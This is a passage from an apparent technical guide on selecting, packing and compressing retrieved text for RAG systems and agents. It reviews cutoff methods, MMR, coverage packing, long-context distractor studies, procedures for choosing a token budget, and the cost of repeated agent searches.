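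Other methods cut the list where the scores drop. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, proposed Adaptive-k, which sorts the passages by similarity to the question and cuts at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. In the example, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.25, so the cut falls after B and removes C. To guard against such errors, Adaptive-k keeps five more passages after the cut.

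Adaptive-k is most useful when the amount of relevant text varies a lot. Taguchi and colleagues tested it on questions that require collecting facts from all over a text of 100,000 tokens. As the relevant part grew from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, Adaptive-k's recall fell from 76% to 67%. Recall with a fixed budget of 5,000 tokens fell from 52% to 8%, since that budget can hold at most a tenth of 50,000 tokens. A fixed budget of 50,000 tokens had higher recall than Adaptive-k throughout, but it uses that much text even when only 5,000 tokens are relevant.

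Gaps between scores are a poor guide when relevant passages score very differently, as they often do for multi-hop questions. In *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that Adaptive-k kept only 64% of the relevant passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their method finds the bend in the curve of sorted scores, tries cut-offs near it, and picks the one after which the remaining scores look most like noise, as measured by their fit to a generalised Pareto distribution. This kept 94% of the relevant passages and raised the share of correct answers from 47.5% to 58.6%. On MuSiQue, however, the share of correct answers was about one percentage point lower than with Adaptive-k.

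These results are better evidence against cutting the list too early than for the new method. Song and colleagues used the relevance labels to find the best possible cut-off, and even that had a recall of 96% to 97% and a precision (the share of kept passages that are relevant) of only 52% to 54%. Apparently about half the passages in these lists counted as relevant, and keeping nearly every passage was close to the best policy.

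Irrelevant passages near the top can also mislead a cut-off rule. In *List-aware Reranking-Truncation Joint Model for Search and Retrieval-augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compare two lists with ranking scores of 0.89 and 0.90. The second has two irrelevant documents near the top, so the truncation model cuts it early and loses relevant documents further down. After truncation, the first list scores 25.8 and the second scores 19.4. Their model avoids this problem by deciding the order and the cut-off together, one document at a time.

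### Penalising repetition

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, is the standard way to avoid near-duplicates. It picks passages one at a time. At each step it takes the passage $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\,\text{sim}(i,j),$$

where $\text{rel}(i)$ is the passage's relevance score, $S$ is the set already chosen, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two passages. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much relevance counts compared with novelty.

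In the example, A goes first because it has the highest score. Suppose B's similarity to A is 0.95 and C's is 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.7$, B gets $0.595 - 0.285 = 0.31$ and C gets $0.42 - 0.06 = 0.36$, so C is next. A and C together use 290 tokens, so B no longer fits in a budget of 400.

| Rule | Budget of 300 tokens | Budget of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order, stop at the first passage that doesn't fit | A | A, B |
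| Rank order, skip passages that don't fit | A, C | A, B |
| MMR, $\lambda = 0.7$ | A, C | A, C |

The margin is narrow, because B overtakes C once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75. *AdaGReS* (2025) presents a related method that sets this trade-off automatically from the candidates and the token budget. The method may still set the trade-off badly when a few near-copies are mixed in with many varied passages.

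The evidence for MMR in RAG is weak. In Bala's experiment on HotpotQA, MMR scored an F1 of 0.410, compared with 0.400 for rank order. Derehag and colleagues tried it before truncation and rejected it. MMR needs a similarity measure that distinguishes repeated passages from others, but with the embeddings they used, passages on the same topic were only 0.008 more similar on average than passages on different topics, so MMR penalised all passages about equally.

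Removing exact repeats can also hurt performance. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed them in a system that retrieves old conversation turns, and its overall score on the MemoryAgentBench test fell from 48.3% to 45.9%. The whole loss came from tasks in which the model learns from worked examples. Either the repeats were useful in those tasks or removing them disrupted the examples.

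### Budgeted coverage

MMR asks whether a passage resembles those already in the prompt, but not how many tokens it needs or whether it covers a new part of the question. Bala built a packer that considers all of these. It scores a whole set of snippets $S$ at once, subject to the token budget:

$$F(S) = 1.0\,\text{Rel}(S) + 0.5\,\text{Query}(S) + 0.4\,\text{Repr}(S) + 0.3\,\text{Div}(S)$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Rel adds up the relevance of the snippets. Query counts how many different content words of the question they contain. Repr measures how well they represent the candidates as a whole, with a cap so that near-copies can't keep adding to it. Div favors drawing on several documents by taking the square root of each document's total relevance and adding the results. Two snippets with relevance 0.5 contribute $\sqrt{1} = 1$ before scaling if they come from the same document and $2\sqrt{0.5}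 = 1.41$ if they come from different ones.

Every term except relevance has diminishing returns, so snippet B adds less once snippet A is in the set. Mathematicians call such functions submodular, and greedy algorithms usually handle them well. Bala's algorithm repeatedly adds the snippet with the largest gain per token among those that still fit. It then compares the whole set with the best single snippet and keeps whichever scores higher.

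That last check matters when budgets are tight. Suppose the budget is 200 tokens and only relevance counts. C has the most relevance per token and goes in first, leaving 110 tokens, too few for A or B. C scores 0.60 and A alone would score 0.90, so the algorithm returns A. Replacing C with A loses the answer, so a higher score under the objective does not guarantee a better prompt.

Bala compared the packer with other methods in the HotpotQA experiment with the 160-token budget. All of them started from the same candidates.

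| Method | F1 | Exactly correct | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 compression | 0.326 | 23.3% | 130 |
| Rank order | 0.400 | 30.6% | 151 |
| MMR | 0.410 | 31.3% | 152 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 0.429 | 33.1% | 152 |
| Coverage packer | 0.451 | 35.9% | 146 |

On HotpotQA, the gain over rank order held at all four budgets from 96 to 224 tokens, with Qwen readers of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and with small readers from two other model families.

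The packer showed no consistent gain over the hand-tuned rule. That rule prefers snippets that add new words from the question and come from new documents, so it roughly approximates two of the packer's four terms. In 12 of 14 comparisons, the two methods had no statistically clear difference. The packer won once, in the table above, and lost once, with a 14-billion-parameter reader. Bala points out that one win in 14 is about what chance would produce. A developer who already has a similar rule has little reason to replace it.

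The packer also needs retrieved results that contain both the relevant passages and irrelevant ones it can leave out. On MuSiQue, the top five results contained all the gold documents for only 18% of questions, and the packer did no better than rank order (a difference in F1 of −0.003). Retrieving 12 results instead of five didn't help. On CovidQA, most of the retrieved text was already relevant, and the packer again produced no clear gain.

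A coverage rule probably adds less at budgets of thousands of tokens, though none of this shows how much. On LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, a well-ranked list packed in rank order keeps 97% to 98% of the gold evidence in 4,000 words, which leaves little for a better rule to recover.

### A 5,000-token cap on agent memory

The October 2026 experiments by Bao and colleagues used budgets closer to those of working systems. They compared elaborate memory systems for AI agents with RAW-RAG, a deliberately simple one. RAW-RAG splits past conversations into 256-token pieces, retrieves 128 of them by embedding search, reranks those with a cross-encoder and passes the top 15 to the reader model.

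The memory systems sent their readers very different amounts of text, so Bao and colleagues repeated the MemoryAgentBench test with a limit of 5,000 tokens. They left each system's retrieved entries unchanged and kept whole entries from the start of the list until the next one didn't fit. The reader was GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Average tokens, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
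| MemMachine | 26,297 → 4,479 | 35.5% → 31.6% |
| EverMemOS | 15,395 → 4,161 | 36.5% → 33.7% |
| EMem | 2,638 → 1,418 | 38.4% → 37.6% |
| Mem0 | 3,573 → 1,961 | 45.3% → 44.7% |
| RAW-RAG | 3,916 → 3,916 | 48.3% → 48.3% |

MemMachine lost 83% of its text but only 3.9 points. RAW-RAG never reached the limit and had the highest score before and after the cap. The cap was somewhat unfair to the other systems, whose developers had tuned them for longer prompts. The cap was also applied with the rule that drops C in the 300-token example, so skipping entries that didn't fit might have reduced the losses.

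On three other tests, RAW-RAG itself went over the 5,000-token limit, mainly because it expands each selected piece to the complete conversation turns around it. Bao and colleagues turned off this expansion for every prompt over the limit, which brought them all under it without dropping any of the 15 pieces.

| Test | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 4,779 → 4,754 | 89.1% → 89.4% |
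| LongMemEval | 11,356 → 4,144 | 87.5% → 89.2% |
| MEME | 11,986 → 4,173 | 39.3% → 38.2% |

The expansion had nearly tripled the text on LongMemEval and MEME with no consistent benefit. The differences in accuracy are small, and some are noise. On LoCoMo, most of the improvement came from questions whose prompts hadn't changed. Their scores changed because Bao and colleagues generated and graded every answer again. Some types of question changed more than the average. On LongMemEval, accuracy rose by eight points on questions about time and fell by almost three on questions that draw on several sessions.

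### Pruning and compressing passages

A system can shorten passages instead of leaving them out. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), this step usually follows reranking.

Extractive pruning deletes sentences and leaves the rest unchanged. *Provence* (2025) builds this into a reranker, so one model both scores a passage and marks which of its sentences to keep, anywhere from none to all. RECOMP's simpler extractive version compares each sentence's embedding with the question's and keeps the closest ones. Abstractive compression writes a new, shorter text. RECOMP's abstractive version combines several documents in one summary. *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that RECOMP can also return nothing if the retrieved text is unhelpful.

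*RAGOCR* (2026) classifies all methods that delete or rewrite text as hard compression. Soft compression replaces the text with a short series of vectors that are fed directly to the reader model.

### When shortening destroys the answer

Deleting individual tokens, as LLMLingua-2 does, can break up the answer itself. In Bala's experiment, the answer appeared in the prompt 24 percentage points less often with LLMLingua-2 than with the coverage packer. LLMLingua-2 also used fewer tokens, but that doesn't explain its low F1 of 0.326, because rank order with a 128-token budget still scored 0.368. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (Guo, Zhang and Ren, 2026) reports a similar loss with larger prompts. When LLMLingua-2 compressed the top five documents to a quarter of their length, average accuracy on five tests fell from 70.5% to 59.5%.

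Pruning whole sentences keeps names and numbers intact but can separate them from the facts they belong to. Suppose the railway history reads: "The company turned to William Henry Barlow. He designed the bridge that replaced Bouch's." The second sentence matches the Tay question much more closely than the first. A pruner that judges each sentence alone may keep only the second, so the reader can't tell who "he" is. EXIT, another extractive tool, reduces this risk by using the surrounding text when it classifies a sentence.

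A summary written before anyone asks a question is riskier, because it may leave out details the question needs. Bao and colleagues tested this by having a model turn the stored conversations into short factual statements. RAW-RAG's score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7%, with the largest losses on tasks that depend on worked examples.

Another test used the known evidence to pick the best entries, up to 5,000 tokens, from everything that each of seven systems had stored. This largely removes search errors. The two systems that keep the original conversation scored 57.5%, close to the 61.6% for the original evidence. Those that store rewritten text scored much lower, and removing the token limit did not close the gap. Better retrieval can't recover details that a system deleted when it stored the conversation.

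Formatting is the safest text to delete. In preliminary tests, Derehag and colleagues saved 10% of tokens without losing any gold passages, using changes such as removing image descriptions and abbreviating speakers' names and timestamps.

### Results that favour compression

Compression can also improve answers. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested the same compressed text on 8 to 20 reader models, from small open models to leading commercial ones, and compared the results with those for the original passages.

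| Test | Compressor | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Summary | +18.4 |
| HotpotQA | Summary | +13.6 |
| HotpotQA | RECOMP, extractive | +7.4 |
| HotpotQA | EXIT | +1.7 |
| HotpotQA | RECOMP, abstractive | −0.2 |
| LongMemEval | Summary | +4.2 |
| TriviaQA | Summary | −0.4 |
| NQ-Open | Provence | −2.3 |
| NQ-Open | RECOMP | −2.7 |

The largest gains were on the multi-hop tests, where most of the supplied paragraphs are distractors. The MuSiQue figure is inflated because the summariser could use up to 20 paragraphs, while readers given the original text got only the first eight. RECOMP had an advantage on HotpotQA because its training data came from that dataset. On NQ-Open, which has simpler factual questions, most compressors made results slightly worse. A version of RECOMP that can fall back on the original text gained 1.4 points, although Panthi and Abdelfattah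 tested it with fewer readers.

Compression helped weak readers most. On HotpotQA, extractive RECOMP raised the weakest reader's score by 23.8 points and lowered the strongest reader's by 0.2. For a strong model, compression may therefore save tokens without improving the answers. It also narrowed the gap between these two readers from 31.8 points to 7.8, so it can hide the benefit of switching to a better one. A team testing a new model should also run it on uncompressed text.

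In a recent study of soft compression, Guo and colleagues had a model convert each document in advance into one vector for every 16 tokens, so a 280-token passage becomes 17 vectors. They trained the compressor and reader in two stages. First, the system learned to imitate an ordinary reader that had the full text, using only the questions that reader had answered correctly. Then it trained on the questions the ordinary reader had got wrong, with a reward for each correct answer. Given 5 to 30 documents, the trained system beat the full-text reader by more than two points on average and began its answers 4 to 24 times sooner.

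The comparison favours compression, because the new system had trained on questions from the same five tests and the full-text reader had not, so some of the gain must come from the training. The reader was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and the result may not hold for current models. The method also requires a reader that accepts vectors in place of text, which rules out models available only through a provider's text interface.

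## Deciding how much of the context window to fill

Every packing rule needs a token budget. With a million-token window, an operator can set that budget anywhere from one paragraph to the whole window.

If the operator runs the BrowseComp-Plus questions through GPT-6 Astra without a reranker, sending the model Qwen3-Embed-8B's top 100 results instead of its top five would raise the share of evidence documents that reach the prompt from 14.5% to 47.7%. Roughly 97 of the 100 pages would still contain no evidence. A hundred full pages of average length come to about 785,000 tokens, which the model can accept. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens, each question would cost about $7.85, compared with 3 cents for five truncated pages.

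### The case for including everything

Every method of cutting text from the prompt sometimes removes the answer. Even with a good reranker, cutting to 2,000 words lost 4% of the gold evidence on LoCoMo and 7% on LongMemEval-S. A prompt with the whole conversation loses none. It also needs no reranker, threshold or packing rule, each of which can fail on a new type of question. Full text keeps the context around a fact, such as the sentence that explains who "he" is or a later message that corrects an earlier one. Context windows have grown and prices have fallen, so a cut that was once unavoidable may now save only a few cents.

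If the collection is larger than the window, the operator can still fill the window with the top-ranked text. This makes ranking errors less harmful, because the model still receives an answer ranked 60th.

### The case for including less

A larger budget adds pages that the search returned because they resemble the question, so many of the pages at ranks 6 to 100 are distractors. The reader model may also miss an answer because of its position in a long prompt. Each added token makes every question more expensive and slower to answer, while a cheap reranker can sort 100 truncated pages for about a tenth of a cent.

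Both arguments fit into one equation. Let $C$ be the share of questions with the answer in the prompt, $r$ the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Total accuracy is then

$$A = C\,r + (1-C)\,g.$$

A larger budget raises $C$. If $g$ is zero, raising $C$ from 80% to 90% improves accuracy as long as $r$ falls by less than a ninth, for example from 90% to anything above 80%. The disagreement is mainly about whether $r$ falls for current readers as more irrelevant text surrounds the answer.

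### Early evidence

The best-known early paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt and worst when it was in the middle. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of ChatQA-1.5, a model trained for RAG, stopped improving once it was given about ten passages.

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with different numbers of Wikipedia pages in its prompt. Going from 50 to 100 pages raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points on three tests. Doubling the pages again to 200 lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. On Natural Questions, the search's recall rose from 82% to 87% with that second doubling, so the extra pages hurt accuracy slightly more than the extra answers helped.

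Weaker readers lost much more. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a model all the passages it needed for questions from MuSiQue and then added one distractor. This lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that combine two facts, and by about 14% on those that combine three or four. Their pipeline used Flan-T5-XL, a small and old reader. The position of the relevant passages mattered far less, with an F1 of 0.621 when they were at the beginning, 0.613 in the middle and 0.636 at the end.

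### Length and competition

Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has an interest in the result. One experiment hid a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate in a long text, along with distractors such as a sentence about the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer prompts. But in its basic hidden-sentence test, which tried 11 positions, Chroma found that where the sentence was placed had no notable effect.

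Another of its experiments used 306 questions from LongMemEval. The models answered each question from the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens, and again from about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the short prompt. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. A perfect search and ranking would deliver the short prompt, so the gap is the most that better selection could gain. Much of the gap for the Claude models arose because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

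These experiments don't show whether the harm comes from length itself or from text that competes with the answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested the two separately in a simple lookup task with five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five models kept accuracy at 97% or higher at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four did so up to 32,000. Adding one statement that gave a conflicting value for the same item multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

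*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Up to 100 distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower accuracy. One decoy with the same wording as the evidence but a different number cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two thirds. But nothing in such a prompt shows which number is right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with one decoy and 33% with two, so the reader may have been close to the best possible result. Both experiments are therefore better evidence about contradictory sources than about ordinary distractors. If one page credits the second Tay Bridge to Barlow and another to Bouch, a shorter prompt helps only if the ranking happens to keep the right page.

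Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used more realistic distractors. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage, "hard" distractors, and either random passages or a repeated filler sentence. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 had retrieved for the question but that didn't contain the answer. As the share of hard distractors grew, most of the models lost accuracy quickly at first and then slowly. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total loss came from the first 10% of hard distractors.

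Their explanation uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the model's next word. These weights add up to 1, so distractors take weight away from the gold passage. If a share $p$ of the distractor text is hard, the weight on the gold passage is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}.$$

Here $a$ is the combined pull of the distractors if all are weak, $b$ is their combined pull if all are hard, and $c$ is the pull of the instructions and question. In a long prompt, $a$ and $b$ are much larger than the other terms, so the shape of the curve depends on $b/a$. In one example that Gao and colleagues plot, this ratio is $e^4$, or about 55. The weights in the table are scaled so that the weight with no hard distractors is 100.

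| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the gold passage | 100 | 27 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Removing half of the hard distractors from an entirely hard prompt raises the attention weight only from 1.8 to 3.6, while removing the last 10% raises it from 16 to 100. Attention is not accuracy, but measured accuracy followed a similar curve, and filtering helped substantially only when it removed nearly all the hard distractors.

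The other gains from filtering came mainly from shortening the prompt. Shortening a prompt while keeping the same mixture also removes hard distractors, because $a$ and $b$ are both proportional to the amount of distractor text. These gains therefore need not conflict with the finding that neutral filler is harmless.

A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 of these passages, so the first 10% is already about 100 hard distractors. A system that sends its reader between 5 and 50 search results stays within that first 10%, and the 58% figure doesn't show how much harm the first few distractors do.

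### Newer models on long inputs

The usual long-context test for leading models is MRCR, which requires a model to find one reply in a long conversation with several similar requests. In the eight-needle version, the conversation has eight nearly identical requests, and the model might have to reproduce the reply to the third, so the test includes competing text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores for three models as of March 2026. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, adds two later models, and the last row of the table gives OpenAI's September result.

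| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. In about six months, OpenAI's models went from failing most of these long questions to answering nearly all of them. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, so a newer model does not always handle long prompts better.

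Scores on harder tasks still fall as the prompt gets longer. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a network of linked nodes and asks the model to trace paths through it. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own report, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million on one version of the test. The network also grows with the prompt, so the task itself gets harder. On another version, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, compared with 83.3 for Claude Opus 4.8.

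For the best current models, length alone now causes little loss when the question clearly identifies the text to find. But MRCR is an imperfect guide to RAG because its requests are explicit and only one reply fits. Search results also vary in reliability and date, and a reader has to judge which answers the question.

### Full history against ranked selection

The whole history of a conversation often fits in the context window, so researchers can directly compare supplying all of it with supplying only a ranked selection. Derehag and colleagues did this with their own ranked selection on LoCoMo, using two test protocols.

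| Test and answering model | Full history | Ranked selection | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 77.1%, 26,792 tokens | 91.9%, 3,141 tokens | 14.8 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 91.2%, 20,281 tokens | 93.5%, 3,141 tokens | 2.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6%, about 115,000 tokens | 88.4%, 3,392 tokens | 22.8 |

With the second protocol, full history gained 14.1 points on LoCoMo, while ranked selection, which had less room to improve, gained only 1.6. The gap between them narrowed from 14.8 points to 2.3, so giving a model the whole conversation does not lower scores by a fixed amount. The stronger answering model may explain only part of this change, because the protocols also differ in the grader and the prompts. The remaining gap is about 35 questions, and it compares runs by different teams, because the full-history score came from the EverMemOS developers.

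On LongMemEval-S, where the conversations are more than five times as long, the same answering model did much worse with full history. This is consistent with length still hurting the model. However, the model, GPT-4.1-mini, is a small one from 2025, and another team again produced the full-history score.

Selection scored much higher than full history on average, but the results varied widely by type of question. On questions about a user's preferences, selection scored 96.7% and full history 16.7%. Full history did better on questions about something the assistant had said, scoring 98.2% to selection's 85.7%.

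Using the full history and using selected text differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. At $10 per million tokens, the full history costs 20 to 27 cents per question on LoCoMo and $1.15 on LongMemEval-S, while the selected text costs about 3 cents on either.

### When the budget is too small

With a very small context budget, a system can confidently give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) tested systems that answer questions about collections of scientific papers, using budgets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 characters (roughly 2,500, 7,500 and 12,500 tokens). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them from 0 to 10.

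One question was why RAPTOR, a retrieval method that arranges summaries in a tree, works better when it searches all levels of the tree at once than when it descends from the top. With 10,000 characters, the retrieved text included a description of the top-down method but not the comparison. The reader said the top-down method was better and scored 0. With 30,000 characters, the prompt included the comparison, and the reader scored 10.

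Averages also rose with the budget. The table shows a simple system that splits papers into pieces and retrieves the pieces by embedding search, alone or combined with BM25.

| Collection | Search | 10,000 characters | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 papers on AI memory | Embedding | 6.27 | 7.25 | 7.58 |
| 81 papers on AI memory | Combined | 6.64 | 7.30 | 7.77 |
| 252 papers on language-model design | Embedding | 7.83 | 8.45 | 8.72 |
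| 252 papers on language-model design | Combined | 7.94 | 8.88 | 9.22 |

The system with the highest average on the first collection, 8.04, had no cap and passed entire papers to the reader, about 2.55 million characters (some 640,000 tokens) per question. This is good evidence for including more text, because even a small 2025 model did well with that much. But the system scored only 0.27 points higher than the best capped system, too small a difference to be reliable, and used almost 50 times as much text. At GPT-6 Astra's price, each question would cost $6.40 instead of about 13 cents.

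Some questions scored lower with more text. One asked for the three types of memory error described in the HaluMem paper. Theoria, a system built by Sheverev and colleagues, scored 9.5 with 30,000 characters and 4.5 with 50,000, when the reader substituted a list from a paper on EverMemOS. They present this as a distractor displacing the correct source. But the grader noted that the HaluMem paper was missing from the retrieved text even at 10,000 characters, where the system scored 9.25, apparently without needing the source. The reader seems to have relied on the misleading paper when the correct answer may never have been in the prompt, which is a different failure from overlooking an answer that is there.

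Retrieving only as many passages as a question needs can also make results worse. Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a question required two, three or four passages, and retrieved only that many. On MuSiQue, this did worse than always retrieving five. With embedding search, even perfect predictions lowered F1 from 0.221 to 0.200, because the right passages were often not ranked at the top. Retrieving five passages and having a language model choose among them worked better than either approach. A budget equal to the number of passages a question needs is therefore too small unless the ranking is nearly perfect.

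### Reading one window at a time

A system can also vary the budget by question. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues divided a ranked list of Wikipedia pages into windows and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time, stopping at the first answer. For each window, the model had to give its reasoning, name the page that contained the answer, and then answer or reply that the answer wasn't there.

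The new method matched or slightly beat the best fixed number of pages on all three tests, by at most 0.6 points. It read 65 to 77 pages per question on average. The claim that it saves over half the tokens is based on a comparison with always reading 200 pages, which gives a saving of about 65%. Compared with 100 pages, the best fixed setting, it saves only 29%. Always reading 50 pages used less text than the new method but was 1.0 to 1.9 points less accurate.

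The danger is stopping too early. On windows that contained no relevant page, the model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. If these errors were independent, it would avoid a false answer 46% of the time over one such window, 21% over two and only 4% over four. The true rate of false answers may be lower, since an unlabelled page can sometimes contain the answer. Requiring the model to name its source did not prevent the errors, and adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt did not significantly reduce them.

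Good ranking hides most of this problem. With 60-page windows filled in rank order, the model read fewer than 0.5 irrelevant windows on average before reaching a relevant one. When the researchers reversed the order, the average rose to 3.8 and accuracy fell considerably. Smaller windows contain fewer distractors but give the model more chances to stop too early. Of the sizes they tried, 60 pages worked best.

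Reading in separate windows also suits some questions better than others. If one window gives the wrong designer for the bridge and a later one corrects it, the program stops before it reaches the correction. It can also fail on a question that needs two facts if they are in different windows. The experiments used only Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a current model may be less likely to answer from a window that lacks the answer. An operator can check this by giving the reader windows with the answer removed and counting how often it answers anyway.

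### A procedure for choosing a budget

An operator can find the right budget the same way as the right reranking depth, by testing a few hundred questions with known answers. The operator starts with a small budget and doubles it until the window is full, keeping the ranking, packing rule and instructions the same. The operator records answer-in-context and accuracy at each step and plots both against the budget. The figures below are for an invented test of 300 questions, on the simplifying assumption that the reader never answers correctly when the answer is missing from the context.

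| Budget in tokens | Answer-in-context | Accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 55% | 92% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 65% | 90% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 71% | 89% |
| 16,000 | 84% | 73% | 87% |
| 32,000 | 86% | 72% | 84% |
| 64,000 | 87% | 69% | 79% |

Adding text to the prompt helps up to 16,000 tokens, because the extra answers it contains outweigh the reader model's extra errors. Beyond that, more text adds few answers and the model makes more mistakes. The pattern will differ in other systems.

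| Answer-in-context | Accuracy | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The budget is still cutting off answers | Raise it |
| Rises | Stays level | The reader misses the new answers or loses old ones | Check which questions changed |
| Stays level | Stays level | The extra text neither helps nor harms | Use the smallest budget on the plateau |
| Stays level | Falls | The extra text is hurting the reader | Lower the budget or improve the ranking |
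| Stays level | Rises | Supporting facts are arriving, or the check misses reworded answers | Check the evidence documents and keep raising |
| Low throughout | Low throughout | The search isn't finding the answers | Improve the search |

The last column of the example can mislead, because questions whose answers appear only at larger budgets may be harder. A fairer test uses only the 180 questions whose answer was already in the prompt at 2,000 tokens. If the reader gets 165 of them right at that budget and 150 at 64,000, the added text has reduced the number of correct answers by 15. The operator can then replace the added passages with unrelated text of the same length. If accuracy recovers, the distractors caused the drop and a better reranker should help. If it doesn't, the reader has trouble with length itself. The operator can test for position effects in the same way, by moving the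 passage with the answer to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt.

The most accurate context size is not always the best choice. At $10 per million tokens, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens adds 4 cents per question and raises accuracy by six points, which is about 67 cents per extra correct answer. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds 8 cents and raises accuracy by two points, or $4 per extra correct answer. That two-point gain is also only six questions. If ten answers became right and four became wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Unless errors are very expensive, 8,000 tokens is the better budget here.

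The operator should repeat the test after changing the reader or the reranker. The results for preferences and assistant statements on LongMemEval-S suggest that the operator should also look separately at any type of question that matters on its own. For a search agent, the test has to cover complete runs, because the results of earlier searches take up part of the same window.

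## Managing context over repeated searches

Unlike a system that searches only once, a search agent can try again if its first results don't include the railway history that names Barlow. If those results cover only the collapse of the Tay Bridge, its next query can be "second Tay Bridge engineer". But the earlier results normally stay in its context window, so each search leaves less room for later ones.

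Five results of 512 tokens add 2,560 tokens per search, so 30 searches add 76,800. That is 86% of the evidence budget calculated earlier for gpt-oss-20b, before counting the model's own reasoning. The model also takes in the whole context again at every step. Over 30 searches, its input includes

$$2{,}560 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 30) = 1{,}190{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

of search results, counting repeats. In the experiments of Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort took in about 1.76 million tokens per question over 30 searches.

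Costs grow faster than the number of steps. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) estimated the cost of 600 runs by coding agents and found that a run with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much. Tool results in those runs were short, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens, so web search results probably add more to the cost of each step.

Repeated searching also finds fewer evidence documents than one might expect. With the whole question as the query, Qwen3-Embed-8B puts 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five. If each of 30 searches independently had a 14.5% chance of finding each document, together they would find $1 - 0.855^{30}$, or about 99%, of them. Meng and colleagues' gpt-oss-20b agent, searching whole pages with this embedding model, found 57% in 30 searches. The comparison is rough because agents write their own queries instead of using the whole question, but it suggests that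 later searches often miss the same documents as earlier ones.

A stronger model can keep searching until it runs out of steps. Meng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2, which averaged 74 searches per question and reached their 100-step limit on 354 of the 830 questions. It answered 45.1% of all questions correctly, but about 79% of those it finished.

### What better search results do for an agent

Chen and colleagues gave the same agents two search methods on BrowseComp-Plus. Every model answered more questions correctly with Qwen3-Embed-8B than with BM25, and nearly all needed slightly fewer searches.

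| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embed-8B | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

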